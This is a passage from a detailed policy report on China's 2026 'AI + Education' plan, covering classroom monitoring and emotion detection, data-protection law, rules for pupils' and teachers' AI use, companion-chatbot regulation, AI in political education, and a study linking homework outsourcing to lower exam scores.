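Tablets and cameras also let schools collect data on the people who use them. Measure 6 of the action plan requires digital records for pupils, so that software can adjust what each pupil studies next. Measure 12 calls for schools to build profiles of pupils from big data. Measure 7 covers the analysis of "classroom teaching behaviour" to help teachers improve. In Chinese research on lessons, this phrase usually includes what pupils do. For campus safety, measure 8 would have AI search large amounts of video and other monitoring data for signs of danger and warn staff at once.

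The plan does not mention facial recognition, emotion detection or consent. It mentions privacy only in measure 16, which calls for preventing leaks of private information. A school could keep a pupil's record secure and still use it unfairly, and the plan doesn't specify who may read the records, how long schools may keep them or how a pupil can correct a mistake. The five bodies also want to explore evaluating the whole course of a pupil's learning, in every area from morals to physical education. If these evaluations fed into the record that senior high schools can consider for admission, a bad term at age 12 could count against a pupil applying at 15.

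Some schools already build profiles of their pupils. At Chongqing No. 8 Secondary School, pupils tick answers in their textbooks with pens that record every stroke, and the whole class's answers appear on a screen in under 20 seconds. The pens also record where pupils pause, and a large model turns the data into a profile of each pupil. Zhou Ming, who heads the school's online branch, told Xinhua that the school can now assess how pupils work instead of looking only at their marks (*“AI+教育”，如何“加”出未来*, 2026). A long pause in the middle of a proof may well show a teacher where a pupil got stuck, but the pupil may also have been thinking carefully or been interrupted.

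### Plans in Yunnan, Guizhou, Shanghai and Beijing

The most far-reaching plans are provincial. Reuters found that Yunnan, in the south-west, intends to use AI to record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms. Neighbouring Guizhou is introducing facial recognition and behaviour analysis in classrooms. Shanghai is deploying systems to monitor pupils' mental and physical health, and Beijing also plans to use AI in health monitoring.

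The provincial counterparts of the five central bodies issued Yunnan's own "AI + Education" plan in August 2026, with 15 tasks and a target date of 2030. Kunming Daily's *云南全学段普及人工智能通识教育* (2026) summarises the plan's rules on AI lessons, teacher training and fibre-optic school networks but does not mention classroom recording. The recording project may therefore come from another document or be only a small part of the plan.

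Yunnan has more than six million school pupils. At 45 to a class, they fill about 140,000 classrooms, so 14,000 classrooms would be roughly one in ten. Recording six lessons a day in each of those 14,000 rooms, 200 days a year, would produce 16.8 million recordings annually. No education department could watch them all, so the software would largely determine which lessons anyone looked at.

"Health monitoring" can mean very different things. At Liaoshen Street No. 2 Primary School in Shenyang, heart-rate monitors measure how hard pupils are exercising in physical education and give safety alerts, Xinhua reports. A teacher who gets an alert can tell the child to sit down. Mental health monitoring could be a yearly questionnaire or software that scans faces for signs of depression, and it is unclear which Shanghai has in mind. A wrong alert about a pupil's mental health would do more harm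 than one about heart rate, especially if it stayed in the pupil's digital record.

The first principle of Beijing's 2024 work plan for AI in education calls for technical tests, guidelines and public supervision to prevent ethical and ideological problems and lazy thinking. It does not list privacy among these risks. The plan also calls for a system for sharing education data, whose participants would include AI companies.

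### How software analyses a lesson

A typical system works from a video with sound:

1. Speech recognition software transcribes the lesson and notes the time of every word.
2. Another program separates the speakers. It cuts the sound into short pieces, describes the voice in each piece with a list of numbers, and groups the pieces whose numbers are similar. The largest group is usually the teacher.
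3. A language model labels each passage, for example as an explanation, an open question, a pupil's answer or praise. Image recognition can add raised hands or writing on the board.
4. The system counts the labels and presents the results as charts.

Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University's AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System* describes a platform that combines the writing on the board, lecturers' digital lesson plans and recordings of exchanges between lecturers and students.

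Mistakes in the early steps carry over into the charts. Pupils sit far from the microphone, talk at the same time and often have similar voices. If the software attributes a pupil's answer to the teacher, the charts will overstate how much the teacher talked.

### The student-teacher method

The student-teacher (S-T) method, one of the simplest ways to code a lesson, is older than this software. An observer records a T or an S every 30 seconds. T means the teacher is doing something such as explaining, asking a question or writing on the board. S covers everything else, including pupils' activity and silence.

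A 45-minute lesson gives 90 samples. If 63 of them are T, the teacher share is 63/90, or 0.70. The observer also counts unbroken runs of the same letter. If there are 28 runs, there were 27 switches between teacher and pupils, so the turn-taking rate is 27/90, or 0.30.

By the usual thresholds, a lesson with a teacher share of 0.7 or more is a lecture, and one with a share of 0.3 or less is a practice lesson. A lesson with a turn-taking rate of at least 0.4 is a dialogue, and the rest are mixed. The lesson in this example only just counts as a lecture. If the observer had written S instead of T once, the teacher share would have been 0.69 and the lesson would have been mixed, so a headteacher should not rely heavily on the label.

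The method cannot show whether pupils learned anything. A teacher who explains fractions clearly can get the same figures as one who dictates definitions. The figures would also be the same whether 20 pupils answered questions or three answered them all. During exercises, a sleeping pupil counts towards S as much as one who is solving problems.

AI can sample a lesson far more often than a person can, but the old thresholds don't work at that rate. If software coded the same lesson every second, it would take 2,700 samples. To reach a turn-taking rate of 0.4, teacher and pupils would have to switch 1,080 times, or once every two and a half seconds. Even a lively discussion would count as a lecture or a mixed lesson. Developers who use these labels need to keep the 30-second interval or set new thresholds, and schools should ask which they have done.

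### Emotion and attention detection

A camera can record a raised hand, but software has to infer anger or concentration from other signs, and the inference is weak.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and make the same face for different reasons. Angry adults scowled only about 30% of the time. Suppose this also holds for children, two pupils in a class of 40 are angry, and 10% of the other 38 scowl because they are concentrating or can't read the board. On average, 0.6 angry pupils and 3.8 others will be scowling, so if software labels every scowling pupil as angry, about 86% of those labels will be wrong.

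Attention is no easier to detect, because where pupils look does not reliably show whether they are thinking about the lesson. A pupil looking out of the window may be working out the answer. Some companies try to measure attention with headbands that pick up electrical signals from the brain. Blinking and frowning also produce electrical signals, often stronger ones, so a fidgety child may get a poor reading for reasons unrelated to attention.

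Developers could test such a detector by interrupting pupils at random moments and asking what they were thinking about. They would need to do this in ordinary classrooms, with pupils of different ages, and to publish how often the detector was wrong. Even a detector that passed would measure only attention, and pupils can listen closely to a lesson that is far too hard for them.

### The disputes of 2018 and 2019

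Chinese schools were recording and analysing classrooms before the plan. In 2018 Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, in eastern China, installed a "smart classroom behaviour management system" that scanned the class every 30 seconds, or 80 times in a 40-minute lesson. According to Best Practice AI's *China's Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School monitors students through facial recognition cameras*, the system could tell whether pupils were reading, listening or napping. It also looked for expressions such as happiness, fear, anger and confusion, and gave each pupil a real-time score for attentiveness.

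The project caused an outcry in China and abroad. The school replied that it did not keep the images and stored the data on its own server. These measures reduced the risk of a leak but did not address pupils' objections to the scores themselves.

A year later, a primary school in Jinhua, in the same province, had pupils wear headbands from the company BrainCo. A light on the front, visible to the whole class, glowed red when the headband classified a pupil as concentrating and blue when it classified the pupil as distracted. The system also sent results to teachers and parents. After a video of the lessons spread online in October 2019, the district education bureau told the school to stop using the headbands.

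That September, Lei Chaozi, then head of the Ministry of Education's science and technology department, had already said that the ministry would restrict and regulate facial recognition, after China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing drew criticism for using it to check students' attendance and behaviour in class. He advised schools to collect as little personal data as possible, especially biometric data. The same department, under Zhou Dawang, presented the action plan in 2026. The plan does not mention facial recognition, so it does not contradict Lei's advice outright, but it is hard to build detailed profiles of pupils while collecting as little personal data as possible.

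Public opposition also persists. In November 2026 a screenshot of a new AI monitoring system in Nanjing University's classrooms set off an intense debate online, according to China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026). Students at a leading university are adults and can complain publicly, which will be much harder for primary pupils in Yunnan.

### What the law allows

China had no general law on personal data at the time of the disputes in Hangzhou and Jinhua. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. It classes all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, and biometric and health data as sensitive at any age. Anyone who handles sensitive data must have a specific purpose, a sufficient need and strict safeguards, and must assess the risks beforehand. Organisations that handle data about children under 14 must also get consent from a parent or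 guardian and have special rules for that data.

The age limit covers primary school and roughly the first two years of junior high. An older pupil's face and heart rate are still sensitive data, but homework results, for example, generally are not.

Rules on facial recognition followed in June 2025. Organisations may use the technology only when a specific purpose requires it, and in the way that affects people least. They must keep face data on the device that collected it, unless the person separately agrees to its transfer or the law provides otherwise. They can't make facial recognition the only way to check identity if another method would work as well. Organisations that store the faces of 100,000 or more people must register with the provincial internet regulator. Yunnan's system would pass this threshold if it stored pupils' faces, because 14,000 classes of 45 have 630,000 pupils.

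The rules work much better at a school gate than in a classroom. At the gate, a pupil whose parents refuse consent can show a card instead. A classroom camera filming 40 pupils can leave one out only if the school seats that pupil out of view or the software first recognises the pupil's face.

China's facial recognition rules fit emotion detection even less well, because they concern technology that identifies people. Software that reports that five unnamed pupils look bored might not be covered. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but China's rules contain no such ban.

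By law, an organisation that films a public place to protect public safety may not use the footage for anything else without separate consent. If a school corridor counts as a public place, the school could not use safety-camera footage from it to judge pupils' behaviour without that consent. The rule is less certain to cover classrooms, which are not open to the public.

Consent is also a weak safeguard when the school asks for it. School is compulsory, and parents may sign because they fear their child will otherwise be at a disadvantage. A public school might even argue that it does not need their consent, since the law makes an exception for data that an organisation needs to carry out its legal duties. Families would be better protected if the Ministry of Education, rather than each school that buys a system, decided which uses are necessary.

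### Feedback, safety and pressure on teachers

The best argument for recording lessons is that teachers rarely get useful feedback. A village teacher may go a whole term without a visit from a subject specialist. Software could show the teacher how often pupils explained their reasoning, and colleagues elsewhere could discuss a recording. Yunnan plans at least 50 groups in which teachers from different schools study AI teaching together, and these groups could hold the discussions.

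Some evidence suggests that automated feedback changes how teachers teach. *Improving Teachers' Questioning Quality through Automated Feedback* (2023), by Dorottya Demszky and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 523 maths and science teachers in Utah. Teachers who received feedback on questions that press pupils to explain their thinking asked 20% more of these questions, with no detectable change in their other teaching practices. Some teachers doubted the feedback's accuracy or worried about data security, and some did not know they had received it. The trial supports giving teachers specific advice on one habit, but not a general score.

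The software in Utah was meant to advise teachers. Peking University reports that the platform at Sun Yat-sen University also sends its results to administrators. If those results can affect promotions, teachers have a reason to improve them. They could raise their turn-taking rate by asking a string of yes-or-no questions, which would make the lesson worse. They might also avoid unplanned discussions, or remarks that could look politically unwelcome in a searchable transcript. Teachers have less say than parents over the recording and analysis, because the law lets employers process staff data without consent where personnel management requires it.

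A school could avoid most of this pressure by giving the analysis only to the teacher and deleting the recording after a few weeks. Administrators would object that weak teachers could then ignore the advice, but they could still visit those teachers' lessons, as they do now, and talk to them afterwards.

Safety is a stronger reason for monitoring, but it seldom requires building a profile of anyone. A camera can detect a crowd crush on a staircase without recognising faces, and a heart-rate monitor can alert a teacher without storing the reading after the lesson. Schools need to identify people for a few tasks, such as keeping strangers out or finding a missing child, but these tasks don't require cameras that monitor pupils' expressions in class.

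## Rules on pupils' use of AI and on what it may say

Schools can't see what pupils ask a chatbot at home. The main national rules on such use are in the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), which covers tools that produce text, pictures, sound or video. It is a companion to the same ministry committee's May 2025 guide to AI lessons.

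### Limits for pupils and teachers

The committee bars primary pupils from using "open-type (开放式) content generation functions independently", but their teachers may use such tools in class as an aid. Junior high pupils may explore the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent", for example by looking for weak steps in a chatbot's argument. Senior high pupils may do "exploratory learning" that draws on how the technology works, such as finding out why a model answers the same question differently each time.

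The committee defines neither "open-type" nor "independently". The first term clearly covers a chatbot that will write anything on request and excludes a spelling program with fixed exercises, but the characters in AI-generated picture books, which the committee suggests younger pupils talk to, fall somewhere in between. It is also unclear whether a child with a parent in the next room is using AI independently. Mo Ziqing, the sixth-grader in Shenyang whom Xinhua presented as doing most of the work herself, may be breaking the rule when she checks her maths with Doubao, because she is still at primary school.

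The rules on homework and examinations apply at every age, and the committee words most of them as advice. Pupils should "avoid simply copying" AI-generated content in homework. They should not overuse AI in tasks that call for creative or personal expression, or ask it for information before consulting good textbooks. They should also avoid using AI in tests. The committee uses the word "never" only about cheating. Handing in a chatbot's essay breaks the rules, but asking a chatbot to criticise a draft probably does not. It is less clear whether a pupil may rewrite a chatbot's essay sentence by sentence.

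Teachers "shall not use GenAI as a substitute for teaching". They may not directly use AI to answer pupils' questions, or enter personal information or exam questions into AI tools. They should also avoid using AI output directly to evaluate pupils. Less than a year later, the five bodies promoted AI marking, question answering and tutoring in the action plan. The two may be compatible if "directly" means without a teacher first reading and correcting the AI's answer. But that reading would not cover Funan's high school, where AI agents respond to thousands of pupils and no teacher could read every exchange. The committee also recommends AI "digital teachers" for places short of staff, as long as they refer complex questions to a person.

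The ministry followed this with a guide for teachers containing 18 examples of conduct, which Sichuan University's library lists under 28 November 2025. According to Changchun University of Science and Technology, the organisers of a 2026 collection of model cases ask teachers to pick one of these examples and contrast proper with improper use.

### Enforcement

The committee sets no penalties and leaves supervision to education departments, schools, teachers and parents. The ministry has stronger tools for enforcing other rules. In a notice of 20 March 2026, the Ministry of Education (教育部) ordered another year of action against secret timetables, illegal holiday classes and too many examinations. It backed the order with unannounced inspections, a public complaints channel and files on schools' compliance. The main text of the notice does not mention pupils' use of AI.

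Copying homework is also hard to prove. The committee rightly warns teachers against relying too heavily on software meant to detect it. If such software wrongly flagged 2% of the essays that pupils wrote themselves, a class of 40 honest pupils who each write 20 essays a year would face 16 false accusations.

Most misuse probably happens out of teachers' sight. Since 2021 pupils have generally not been allowed to bring their phones into school, but chatbots are free on any phone at home. Zou (2026) reports in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* that many pupils at a rural primary school in Hunan use AI on their grandparents' phones while their parents work in the cities.

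Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, told Guangming Daily that schools are increasingly unable to control pupils' use of AI and that a ban may only lead pupils to hide it. Cai prefers the approach of the ministry's November 2026 literacy framework, which focuses instead on how much pupils use AI, who judges the result and how they record the process. For example, a teacher could ask pupils to submit the questions they asked the chatbot along with the essay. Sun Hongyan, a researcher who surveyed pupils' use of AI, suggests that they mark the steps in their homework where AI helped. Dishonest pupils could leave some steps unmarked, but teachers could at least discuss with the others how they used AI.

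The framework does not introduce checks on pupils' chatbots, although Xinhua reported that it called for regular monitoring "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". The ministry's covering notice puts monitoring under the assessment of pupils' AI literacy, and the instruction to avoid misuse under teaching.

### Measure 16

Measure 16 of the action plan is mainly about products. The Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies want security standards that differ by category and grade (分类分级), but they do not define the grades. A sensible system would have light checks for timetable software and much heavier ones for a chatbot that talks to seven-year-olds. The five bodies also want to:

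- review education large models, so that what they generate is "positive, healthy" and oriented towards social good
- set standards for testing AI applications, including their algorithms and data
- replace pirated software with legal copies
- manage the entry of AI into campuses more strictly and set rules for using smart devices
- improve the system of assessment and filing, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

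The Chinese word for security, 安全, also means safety, so a security review can cover harmful answers as well as hacking.

The five bodies name four kinds of harm that these checks should prevent: forgery and fraud, academic misconduct, exam-oriented "rat races" and leaks of private information. A review before release works well for leaks and fraud, because reviewers can check whether an app encrypts pupils' data or will write a fake school notice asking parents for money. They can do much less about cheating, because a tool that explains how to structure an essay can usually write one too. Rat races come from competition between families, and even a secure app for practice exercises could make them worse.

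The list doesn't mention wrong answers or pupils who stop thinking for themselves. The five bodies may have meant to cover both by requiring applications to conform to the "laws of education" (教育规律), meaning principles of how children learn and develop rather than statutes.

No separate national rule on bringing AI into campuses seems to have followed in 2026. Schools still depend on the 2025 guide, in which the committee asks education departments to keep whitelists of generative tools that schools may use. The ministry's March notice also mentions a "whitelist" for schools, but that one covers outside activities that take up teachers' time.

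### From the developer to the classroom

A small company that built a reading tutor for fourth-graders on one of Alibaba's models would first have to go through China's registration system for algorithms, which is not specific to education. Providers of algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment, as Xie, Ren and Zhou (解石坡、任正奇、周浪西, 2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. A 2023 regulation extends these duties to generative AI services for the public.

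The assessment consists largely of test questions. Under a technical document from 2024, developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to provoke unacceptable answers, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions. Alibaba would carry out this assessment for its model, and the small company could then usually go through a simpler registration with the provincial internet regulator.

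The next step is the security review for education models. The five bodies do not specify who conducts it, what a model must do to pass, or whether an app built on someone else's model needs its own review. The local education department would then decide whether to put the tutor on its whitelist, and the school would decide whether to use it. The company would also need parents' consent to handle the children's personal data.

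If Alibaba updated the underlying model after the review, the tutor could start explaining a poem differently, even though the small company had changed nothing. The five bodies want technical monitoring but do not say whether an updated model needs a new review.

A chatbot that a pupil installs at home has to pass only the general checks, so the strictest checks apply to the products pupils are most likely to use with a teacher nearby.

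### Companion chatbots

On 10 April 2026, the same day as the action plan, China published its first rules on chatbots that play the part of a friend, partner or relative, and the rules took effect on 15 July, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. The internet regulator and four other bodies issued them as a formal order, No. 21, according to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. The Ministry of Education was not one of them. Unlike the action plan, the order binds companies directly.

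The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the main duties. Companies may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, meaning anyone under 18. They need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. They must identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Parents must be able to see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. If a user seems suicidal, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

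An official told CGTN that AI could help in education and elderly care, but that concerns about minors' mental well-being were growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which had first focused on controlling content. Just Security reports that some parents of small children who use AI companions heavily are relieved.

Education services are exempt from the rules if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction, so an ordinary AI maths tutor is not covered. AI study companions are harder to classify. In the 2025 guide, the committee suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over schoolwork, with teachers and parents supervising. A study companion that comforted a 12-year-old every evening could be covered, and its provider would then need a guardian's consent.

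Dong and Wang (董慧娟、汪彬, 2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, also criticise the definitions. They propose a general definition with a list of examples, and separate duties for companies that provide such services directly and those that provide them indirectly. They want regulators to consider users' mental state when deciding who needs special protection.

Unlike the 2025 guide, the companion rules carry penalties. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a tiny sum for a large company, but the authorities can also stop a service from registering new users or shut it down. Identifying minors will be harder. If a nine-year-old uses a grandmother's phone, the app may show the safety warnings for elderly users instead of switching to the mode for minors.

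### AI for political education

Ideological and political education is compulsory in Chinese schools. Pupils study "Morality and Rule of Law" for the first nine years and "Ideology and Politics" at senior high school, using textbooks that the state compiles. They learn about everyday ethics, the law and how the government works. They also learn patriotism, the history of the Communist Party and Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine named after China's leader.

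In measure 6, the five bodies call for large models for this subject and "immersive" teaching that is "available at all times". In measure 10, they call for better "value alignment" (价值对齐) in education models. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to act as people intend. Here the values are presumably the official ones, since China already requires generative AI services to uphold "socialist core values".

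Teachers of the subject already use general AI tools, such as the assistant Mo Weihong in Xiangtan used to plan lessons around local legal cases. In May 2024, a research institute under the internet regulator presented a more specialised model, trained partly on Xi Jinping Thought. It can answer questions, draft reports and translate, but the institute developed it for research, not schools. For younger pupils, the committee behind the 2025 guide suggests storybook characters that draw on "revolutionary culture" (红色文化), which celebrates the Party's revolution.

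A classroom model would probably search a collection of approved texts, write an answer from the passages it finds and run the answer through a filter. It could explain clearly and accurately what a constitution is for, but a pupil who asked how many people died in the famine of 1959–61 might get a refusal or a sentence from the textbook. Developers cannot block all political questions, because a model must answer some about China's political system and history to pass the general tests.

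Chinese officials regard moral education as the "fundamental task" of schools. The committee wants AI use to be "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation". Part of this is uncontroversial, since parents anywhere would object to a school chatbot that encouraged self-harm or ethnic hatred. Supporters can also argue that a chatbot should meet the same standards as a textbook, especially as a pupil using it alone has no teacher to correct it. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which China ratified in 1992, supports protecting children from harmful material.

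But the convention also gives children the right to freedom of thought and to information from a variety of sources, at home and abroad. Critics of China's content controls object that officials treat political disagreement as another kind of harmful material. The companion rules, for example, ban "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that challenge its own, alongside obscenity and violence. A political AI tutor could also influence pupils more than a textbook, because it can respond to each doubt as they express it.

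Pupils may also stop asking questions if they think someone will read them. The five bodies call for digital student records in the same measure as the political models, and they do not rule out storing pupils' questions in those records.

The ministry's literacy framework encourages critical thinking. A ministry official told China Education News Network that it asks pupils to check AI output against what they have learned, factual evidence and "value principles" (价值准则). This works well in maths, where pupils can redo the calculation. In political education, the state approves the textbook, the model and the values, so pupils who compare them are unlikely to find a mistake that all three share.

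## Pupils' use of AI at home and their exam results

When a chatbot does a pupil's homework, the teacher sees better work and may not notice that the pupil is learning less. The best evidence on this "homework outsourcing" in China comes from Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in a county in the centre of the country. They found that exam scores fell by about a fifth within six months of a pupil starting to use AI.

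The pupils chose their own tools, mostly ordinary chatbots, and the data end in June 2025, ten months before the action plan. The study therefore can't show whether the supervised tools in the plan work, but it does show what pupils tend to do with AI without supervision.

### The county and its records

The county has more than a million people and a GDP per head of just under $6,000. The study covers nine schools with 90% of its secondary pupils. Most of the others live in remote rural areas. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of records:

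- monthly closed-book exams in every subject
- weekly homework scores, with the times at which pupils opened and submitted each assignment
- results in the zhongkao and gaokao.

In June 2025 the bureau also asked pupils whether they used generative AI and when they had started. Teachers told them to look up the registration date in their apps, and more than 96% gave usable answers. The share using AI had risen from almost nothing in September 2022 to about 80%, and it jumped when the Chinese company DeepSeek released new models in September 2024 and January 2025. Doubao was the most popular tool, used by 47% of AI users, followed by DeepSeek with 36%, according to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*.

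### Comparing changes instead of scores

Comparing AI users' exam scores with non-users' could be misleading, because stronger or weaker pupils might be more likely to take up AI. Strömberg and colleagues instead compared how much each group's scores changed. Economists also used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study China's satellite lectures.

Suppose pupils who start using AI in January average 101 points in December and 83 in July. Over the same months, pupils who never use it go from 100 to 102. The users lost 18 points while the others gained two, so the estimated effect of AI is −18 − 2 = −20 points. Comparing only the July scores would give −19, because that leaves out the users' one-point lead in December.

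Strömberg and colleagues made this calculation for every starting month, each time comparing against pupils who had not taken up AI by June 2025, and averaged the results. They set the average score of pupils not yet using AI at 100, so a fall of 20 points means 20%.

The method assumes that both groups' scores would have moved in parallel if nobody had used AI. Nobody can observe that, but the scores did move in parallel for the ten months before the users started, when the two groups' exam averages differed by only about 0.2%.

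The groups' recorded home backgrounds were also similar, though the income records look unreliable. About three-quarters of families are listed with incomes below 1,000 yuan a month (roughly $140), in a county where GDP per head is about 3,600 yuan a month.

### Better homework, worse exams

| | Average over all months after starting | Full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | +11% | +18% |
| Time per assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes |
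| Monthly exams | −13% | −20% |
| Zhongkao | about −7% | −24% |
| Gaokao | about −7% | −18% |

For homework and monthly exams, the full effect is the average effect six to ten months after a pupil starts using AI. By then, the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. For the entrance exams, the full effect applies only to pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier.

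Entrance exam scores fall more slowly because the exams cover several years of work. A pupil who took up AI in January 2025 had learned most of the gaokao material without it. The average loss is only about 7% because most users had started recently. For a candidate who would otherwise have scored 500 out of 750, a 7% loss is 35 marks and an 18% loss is 90.

News reports have sometimes confused these figures. *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a fall of 18% to 24% for college entrance exams, but the 24% is for the zhongkao.

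Monthly exam scores fell most in social science subjects such as politics and geography, by 27% on average. They fell by 22% in science and maths, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. The drop was 24% for junior high pupils and 17% for senior high pupils. Teachers told the economists that older pupils had more supervised work and were more restricted in using AI.

Exam scores fell more among pupils who used AI more. Pupils who reported using it for up to an hour a week scored 5% lower, and those who reported five hours or more scored 30% lower. Boys' scores fell slightly more than girls', mainly because boys used AI more. Scores fell by 24% among the best third of pupils and 16% among the weakest third, so AI narrowed the gap between them.

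### Who outsources homework

Pupils who don't use AI almost always take at least 50 minutes over an assignment. The longer they take, the better they do in both homework and exams. More than half of AI users finish in 20 to 50 minutes. Their homework scores are very high, about what Chinese chatbots achieve on similar questions, but their exam scores are very low.

Strömberg and colleagues count pupils who finish in under 50 minutes as outsourcing, and those who finish in under 45 minutes as fully outsourcing. They find that 58% of AI users outsource, as do 81% of those who have used AI for more than five months. Half of these longer-term users outsource fully.

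The remaining fifth of longer-term users still spend 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment. They score higher on homework than non-users who take as long, so they are presumably using AI, but their exam scores are about the same. They were average pupils before they started using AI.

This is probably because they still do much of the thinking. Suppose two pupils have to explain why a dynasty fell. One copies Doubao's answer. The other writes an answer, asks Doubao what is missing and looks it up in the textbook. Both hand in good work, but only the second has practised recalling and organising the facts, as an exam requires.

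That doesn't prove that spending longer on homework would protect everyone. Strömberg and colleagues acknowledge that pupils who kept up their hours may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with AI. They consider stronger motivation a less likely explanation, because these pupils' earlier exam scores were no better than those of the outsourcers. But pupils with the same scores can differ a lot in how hard they work once a shortcut is available. The careful users also did no better in exams than non-users.

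The drop in homework time is also too small to explain the whole fall in exam scores. Pupils saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5–6% of their study time, yet their scores fell by 20%. They probably had AI do weekday tasks as well, which the records do not cover. Pupils who skip the practice may also learn less from the next lesson.

### Why few people noticed

Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the whole county's average exam score by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024. By June 2025 the loss had reached 9.9%. A teacher who sees a pupil in only one subject may find a 20% fall worrying but not extraordinary, since about 4% of single-subject comparisons among pupils who don't use AI show a fall that large.

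Pupils see all their results but may not connect them with their use of AI. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports the researchers' view that AI can give pupils a deceptive sense of fluency because it makes tasks feel effortless.

Among AI users with above-average homework scores, higher homework scores go with lower exam scores, so teachers can't rely on poor homework to spot the pupils who will do badly in exams. This is a problem for the exercise software that the five bodies promote in measure 7. If a pupil's correct answers came from Doubao, the software would move the pupil on to harder work before they had learned the basics.

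### Did AI cause the fall?

The starting dates depend on pupils' memories and on whether they checked their apps. Strömberg and colleagues reply that if pupils had reported dates that were too late, their exam scores would have begun to fall before those dates, which did not happen. If the dates were too early, the fall would look slower than it was, but its final size would be the same.

This reply is less convincing for the earliest users. The economists estimate that the loss five months after pupils started using AI was about 25% in early 2023 and 16% by June 2025. They suggest that pupils or teachers adapted, since the loss shrank similarly among pupils who had all started in October 2022. But the pupils behind the first estimates said they had started before ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022.

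The economists note that some pupils reached OpenAI's models through virtual private networks. Even so, it seems unlikely that pupils could have used the text generators of autumn 2022 for enough Chinese homework to lower their exam scores by a quarter within five months. Either the dates are wrong or something else lowered the scores.

The same doubt applies to the largest entrance exam losses, which were among pupils who had started using AI by June 2023. Few pupils in the county used it then, two months before Doubao's launch. The 16% loss is probably a better guide to the effect of current use, because the pupils in that group had capable free chatbots.

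Alternatively, something else may have led pupils to take up AI and also hurt their results. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, gives the example of parents who leave to work elsewhere. Their children may turn to a chatbot for help and fall behind for other reasons. A new phone is perhaps a more common example, because it gives pupils access to games and videos as well as Doubao.

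Strömberg and colleagues reply that scores almost never fall this far without AI. They found a drop of more than 20% over six months in only five non-users. If family troubles or phones often caused such drops, many more non-users would have had one in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone used AI. Demombynes accepts that such events cannot explain the whole drop among new users but thinks the true effect of AI could be somewhat smaller. If one new user in ten had lost 30% for an unrelated reason, that would explain three of the 20 points.

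The non-users' scores are oddly steady, though. Among so many teenagers, one would expect more than five to do very badly for half a year because of illness, a death in the family or trouble at school.

### An unusually large effect

The fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would take an average pupil from the middle of the year group to about the bottom 8%. Demombynes calls it extraordinarily large and compares it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in a leading Nigerian study.

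The loss is so large partly because Strömberg and colleagues average each pupil's scores over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out, so pupils' averages differ less than their scores in any one subject, and the same fall in points is a larger number of standard deviations. In maths alone the loss is 0.84 standard deviations, which would still take an average pupil to about the bottom fifth. The Nigerian gain is more than a third the size of the maths loss, compared with less than a quarter of the loss in average scores.

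Teachers could also have distorted the monthly results by changing their exams as more pupils used AI. The economists therefore checked exams in which pupils across the county answer the same questions, and found a similar loss of about 23%. They also found that non-users' scores did not depend on how many of their classmates used AI.

The entrance exam results are less certain because pupils sit each exam only once, and the economists had to use an ordinary monthly exam as the "before" score. They point out that the subjects rank in almost the same order by size of loss as in the monthly exams, with the largest losses in social science. Users and non-users had also done equally well in the zhongkao of June 2022, before they had access to AI.

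Readers disagree about how far to trust these results. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, treats them as evidence that teenagers are willingly automating their thinking and learning less. Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* cautions that one study from one country is not conclusive. Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, finds the results consistent with other research on effort and learning, but notes that the platform measures homework time only indirectly and that little is known about the quality of the exams.

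Few other causes would raise homework scores, cut homework time and lower exam scores in the same pupils. A new phone with games, for example, might reduce homework time and exam scores, but it would not raise homework scores. The study therefore gives good reason to think that outsourcing harms learning, but its estimate of the size of the harm is far less certain.

An American study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they built. Most of the researchers work for the education company McGraw Hill. According to FutureEd, Rismanchian worries that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science.

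### What surveys can add

Some Chinese surveys of pupils' AI use cover much more than a single county. One included more than 320,000 pupils, and another, by the China Youth and Children Research Center, included about 8,500.

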